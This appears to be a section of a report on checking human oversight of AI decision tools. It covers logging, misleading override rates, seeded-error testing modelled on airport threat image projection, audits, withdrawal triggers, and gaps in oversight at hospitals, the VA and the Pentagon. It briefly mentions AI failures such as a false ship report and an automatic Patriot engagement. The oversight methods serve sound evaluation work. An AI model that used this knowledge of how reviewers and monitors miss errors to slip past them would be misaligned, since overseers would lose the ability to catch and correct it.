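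The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year already provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. The bill for 2027 could add to it. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' versions as partly an attempt to check the Pentagon's power over policy. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House version, which passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The programme could help the military learn from cases like the false ship report, but it would not set a standard for reviewing targets. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for stronger safeguards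 in the final bill.

The bill's prospects are poor. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing a joint version among Congress's unfinished work. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described the Pentagon's plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command and the uncertain support for it in the bill. The new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and members must start again.

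## Checking that the controls work in use

In the last section's example, the benefits office assumed that staff follow 75% of wrong recommendations. Once the tool is running, the office can measure that share and check whether its controls have changed it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development and clinical trials, treats human review as a control that needs validating, with direct tests of its timing, effectiveness and the ways it can fail.

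### What to record

An investigator should be able to reconstruct from the log what the reviewer saw, what she did and what happened next.

| Item in the log | Misuse it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Input, with the source and date of each entry | Stale records, or cases outside the statement of use |
| Model version and alert threshold | An update that nobody retested |
| Recommendation as it appeared, and the person or program that received it | A new purpose, or a warning lost in a hand-off |
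| Time spent, and the evidence the reviewer opened | Review that is too fast, or that never goes beyond the recommendation |
| Reviewer's decision and reason, including any judgement she recorded first | Recommendations followed as commands |
| Action taken, and when | Action before review, or without any |
| Outcome, including later corrections and appeals | Drift, and errors the reviewer missed |

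A six-second review of a 40-page file shows that the reviewer didn't read it, but a long review time may only mean that the reviewer left the file open while away. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on people supervising AI agents, participants who found a hidden defect tended to spend longer on the task. Those who missed one often remained highly confident, so asking reviewers how well they checked is a poor substitute for testing them.

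The EU AI Act will require less than this table. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. For remote biometric identification, the log must at least record the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It need not include their reasons or the outcome. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. That may be too short for a benefits office if an appeal takes a year, so the office should keep each log until the case can no longer be reopened.

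### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest figure to take from a log is the share of recommendations that reviewers override. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 1%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and reviewers reject ten. Even if all ten overrides are right, 40 errors pass, or 80%. With *e* as the error rate and *o* as a lower override rate:

share of errors that pass ≥ 1 − *o* / *e*

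The true share could be anything from 80% to 100%, because some of the ten overrides may have rejected correct recommendations.

A manager might respond by setting a target override rate of 5%, to match the error rate. Reviewers could meet it by rejecting every twentieth case without reading any. On average, they would catch two or three of the 50 errors and reject about 47 correct recommendations. Their override rate would equal that of a team that had caught every error.

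If the override rate falls from 4% to 2%, the model may have improved, or reviewers may have stopped checking its recommendations. The office should investigate any change in the rate, and measure separately how often staff reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

### Seeded errors

An organisation can measure the first of those shares with seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows to be wrong and places among real or simulated cases. Suppose the benefits office seeds 60 and its reviewers accept 45, or 75%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate, where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96:

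(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The office's earlier estimate of 600 harmful actions a year would range from 504 to 672 because of this uncertainty alone.

The interval covers only chance variation between similar cases. It would be too narrow if one careless reviewer had handled most of the seeds, and it would not apply to real errors that are harder to spot than the seeds. The office should therefore copy its seeds from errors the system has actually made, and report the results by type. If 20 of the 60 seeds involved averaged wages and staff accepted all 20, they accepted 25 of the other 40, or about 63%, and the office would know to start with the wage records.

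Seeded test cases should include some that the system should have flagged but did not. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. A test with only false alerts would not detect that weakness.

The timing of seeded errors matters too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after the AI had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Eleven tasks is a small sample, and the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 38%. Still, an office that seeds several errors in a row and reveals each one may be testing its reviewers when they are most alert, so it should spread the errors over weeks.

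### What airports have learned

For decades, airports have used threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the alarm button, the machine shows whether the threat was one of these images. If it was, she examines the bag again without it.

The best evidence on the method comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to luck. A value of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but the researchers recommend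 at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Four times as many would give about 0.9, according to the formula. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images and 0.9 would have required 728, more than any screener saw. Screeners were by then detecting over 90% of the images on average, which left little difference between screeners to measure. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The researchers advise airports to replace easy images when the average approaches 90%.

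They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who scored higher on inserted images also did better on these tests, with the odds of finding the item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in the image score. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the inserted images. An organisation should likewise expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

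One reason may be that some images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. In Britain, the contractor QinetiQ reviews the quality of image libraries for the regulator, according to its page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. To check that its seeds are not too obvious, a benefits office could ask experienced staff who will not take the test to pick them out of a mixed pile.

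Unlike users of most decision support, baggage screeners search an image themselves, with no recommendation to accept or reject. The airport data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate, so they cannot show whether screeners raised their scores by stopping more harmless bags. An office that uses seeds has to measure wrongly rejected recommendations some other way, for instance by auditing overrides.

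### Seeding in live work

Unlike a fictional gun, which disappears at the press of a button, a false recommendation about a real claimant could stop her income. The safest seed is a closed case with a new name and no link to a living person. The action gate must block any action on a seeded case, and the office should test that block before using the first seed. Every copy needs an identifier so that the office can remove it from reports, training data and other departments' files. Otherwise the test could create the kind of false record that earlier sections describe.

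Seeding should also be fair to staff. Managers should tell them beforehand that it happens, though not when, and explain each seed as soon as the staff member has decided on it. The results should lead to changes in the system, workload or training before anyone considers discipline. At the airport, reaching a reliability of 0.8 required an average of 214 images per screener over six months. An official who sees ten seeds a year would need more than 20 years to see that many, so the office can use the results to judge its team but not an individual official. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which is defensible only with about that many images per screener.

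Seeding also takes time from real cases. At 20 minutes each, 60 seeds take 20 hours. That seems reasonable for an office that suspends people's income based on its review. It isn't worthwhile in an emergency department, where sending a nurse to a fictitious patient takes her away from a real one. An army should never place a false target in a live system.

Those organisations can insert deliberate errors in simulations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category across 200 mammography examinations, without telling the six radiologists who read the examinations. No patient was at risk, but half the cases were malignant and the AI erred far more often than a system in clinical use would, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary work.

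### Audits, appeals, incidents and outcomes

Seeded errors measure how reviewers respond to errors, but not how common errors are. Both can be estimated with a random audit, in which an experienced person decides a sample of cases again from the original evidence, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The sample should include cases that the system did not flag.

Audits need large samples. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, an audit of 300 will contain about 15 wrong ones, and the office would have to audit 1,200 to examine as many wrong ones as 60 seeds provide. Audits are weakest on rare, severe errors, which a sample may miss. They also miss any error in evidence that both the auditor and the system rely on.

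Appeals and complaints cost less to collect, and they often contain facts that were never in the file. But they leave out everyone who never appeals, so nH Predict's reversal rate could not establish its error rate. They also miss most mistaken payments, which people rarely complain about. The office can partly correct for this by auditing a random sample of suspended people who did not appeal. If 10% of their suspensions were wrong, compared with 60% among those who appealed, the office would know that appeals exaggerate the error rate and that many wrongly suspended people never appeal.

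Incident reports can uncover a failure that nobody thought to test for, such as the automatic Patriot engagement, but they cover only what staff notice and feel safe reporting. A rise in reports after a manager promises not to punish anyone may therefore be good news. A department with no reports may have no errors, or it may have no one looking for them.

The decision can change the outcome, so comparing recommendations with later outcomes is a less objective check than it seems. Suppose a sepsis alert correctly flags 100 patients and early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of them. The records will show 60 correct alerts and 40 false ones, and retraining the model on those records would teach it not to flag patients like those 40. The decision can also make a wrong recommendation look correct. If an office stops a claimant's money, she may let her claim lapse, and the office may then count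 the lapse as confirmation that she was cheating. Other decisions leave no outcome to compare. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Where a mistake would do little harm, the organisation can reverse a few decisions and check the results. The bank could release a small random sample of low-value flagged payments and see which ones customers dispute. A hospital can't withhold treatment to test an alert, but it can ask clinicians to judge the records as they stood when the alert appeared, before treatment affected them.

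### When to retrain, narrow or withdraw

An organisation should set its triggers before it has results, because a manager who has spent a year introducing a system will usually find a reason to wait for more data. The benefits office might choose these limits (all invented):

| Finding | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept more than half of the seeded errors | Retrain them, or change the screen or workload, and test again within a month | Head of review |
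| More than 10% of recommendations for one group are wrong | Stop using the tool for that group | A named official outside the fraud team |
| More than 8% of all recommendations are wrong, or suspensions take effect without review | Withdraw the tool until it passes a new test | The same official |
| One wrongful eviction follows a flag | Stop sending flags to the housing office at once | Any reviewer, pending the official's decision |

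If staff accept 45 of 60 seeded errors, the rate is clearly above the first limit, because the whole interval lies above 50%. If they accept 33, or 55%, the interval runs from about 42% to 67%, and the office could reasonably seed more errors before acting. If the harm would be irreversible, the office should stop the action unless the upper end of the interval is below the limit.

Retraining the overseer is the usual response to a poor result, but it is often the wrong one. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether her intervention works. Training helps mainly with the second. If the weekly wages are missing from the file, the office has to supply them. If a supervisor reverses her overrides, the office has to change her authority.

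Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions must suspend its use. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The article sets no numerical threshold for suspension. It also does not clearly require suspension when a risk arises only because staff ignore the instructions, although the deployer has a separate duty to make sure staff follow them. An organisation that takes foreseeable misuse seriously should suspend use in either case.

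The person responsible for withdrawing a system must be able to do so without asking anyone whose budget or targets depend on it. She also needs a working alternative, so the office should occasionally run a day's cases without the system. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends specifying who the reviewer is, what she can decide, when she should intervene and how she escalates a problem, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Restarting the system should require a new test and approval from someone who did not build the fix.

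### Whether organisations do this

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 79% of American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 said they evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them. Only 58% said they did so for all or most models. Another 18% answered that they did not know.

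These figures probably overstate how much checking hospitals do. They are self-reported, only 51% of the hospitals surveyed responded, and a hospital could answer yes after a single accuracy check. The survey did not cover whether reviewers catch errors. It found that 74% of hospitals made several bodies accountable for evaluation. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. The arrangement works in a hospital only if one of those bodies can switch the model off.

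An inspection of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found much less checking. VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. According to TechTarget, thousands of health staff had used them, but the department could not measure how widely they were used for clinical work. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the department did not centrally evaluate the prompts or outputs and had not classed the tools as high-impact under the federal rules. In a January memorandum, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) had already found that the department had no formal mechanism for identifying and tracking the risks of generative AI, and that those introducing the tools had not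 coordinated with its patient safety centre. Without records of clinical use, outputs and risks, a low count of chatbot errors would be no evidence that the tools were safe.

In May 2026, the Pentagon's internal watchdog reviewed the department's 2022 plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). The plan concerns military operations in general rather than AI, but the data it called for would help show whether targeting software makes strikes safer. It set 11 objectives, with 133 actions between them, to be completed by September 2025. All 11 were partly or mostly complete by February 2025, but none was fully complete by the deadline.

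Some of the reasons were ordinary, such as slow hiring. But the committee in charge took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for each action, and then stopped meeting. Departments reported their own progress in an online tool, and a Pentagon policy official told the inspectors that its data were incomplete and inaccurate. After officials proposed cutting the programme in February 2025, the Army stopped funding a platform for recording civilian harm, which was due that October. Central Command had also lost staff before the Minab strike.

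The Joint Staff disputed parts of the review and said it had verified the reported progress against documents. The inspectors replied that they could not confirm this because officials had denied them access to the tool. The under secretary for policy maintained that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed the required official and its civilian protection centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors answered that the law also requires that official to oversee a working policy. Both of their recommendations remained unresolved. The department had also rejected a 2024 recommendation from the Government Accountability Office to set performance goals and measures for the plan, so even completing the plan in full would not have shown whether fewer civilians were dying.

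On the day the review came out, the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the military could have used the defunded database to do so. It also quoted the centre's former chief of harm assessments, who called the review a "whitewash" because it understated how much of the programme was gone.

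In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had scrapped its database of civilian harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up harm assessments. Faster assessments could help families who have waited years for an answer. But an assistant that relies on the same records as the targeting staff could repeat the mistake that caused a strike. The Pentagon could test the assistant first on past strikes where outside investigators have established who died.
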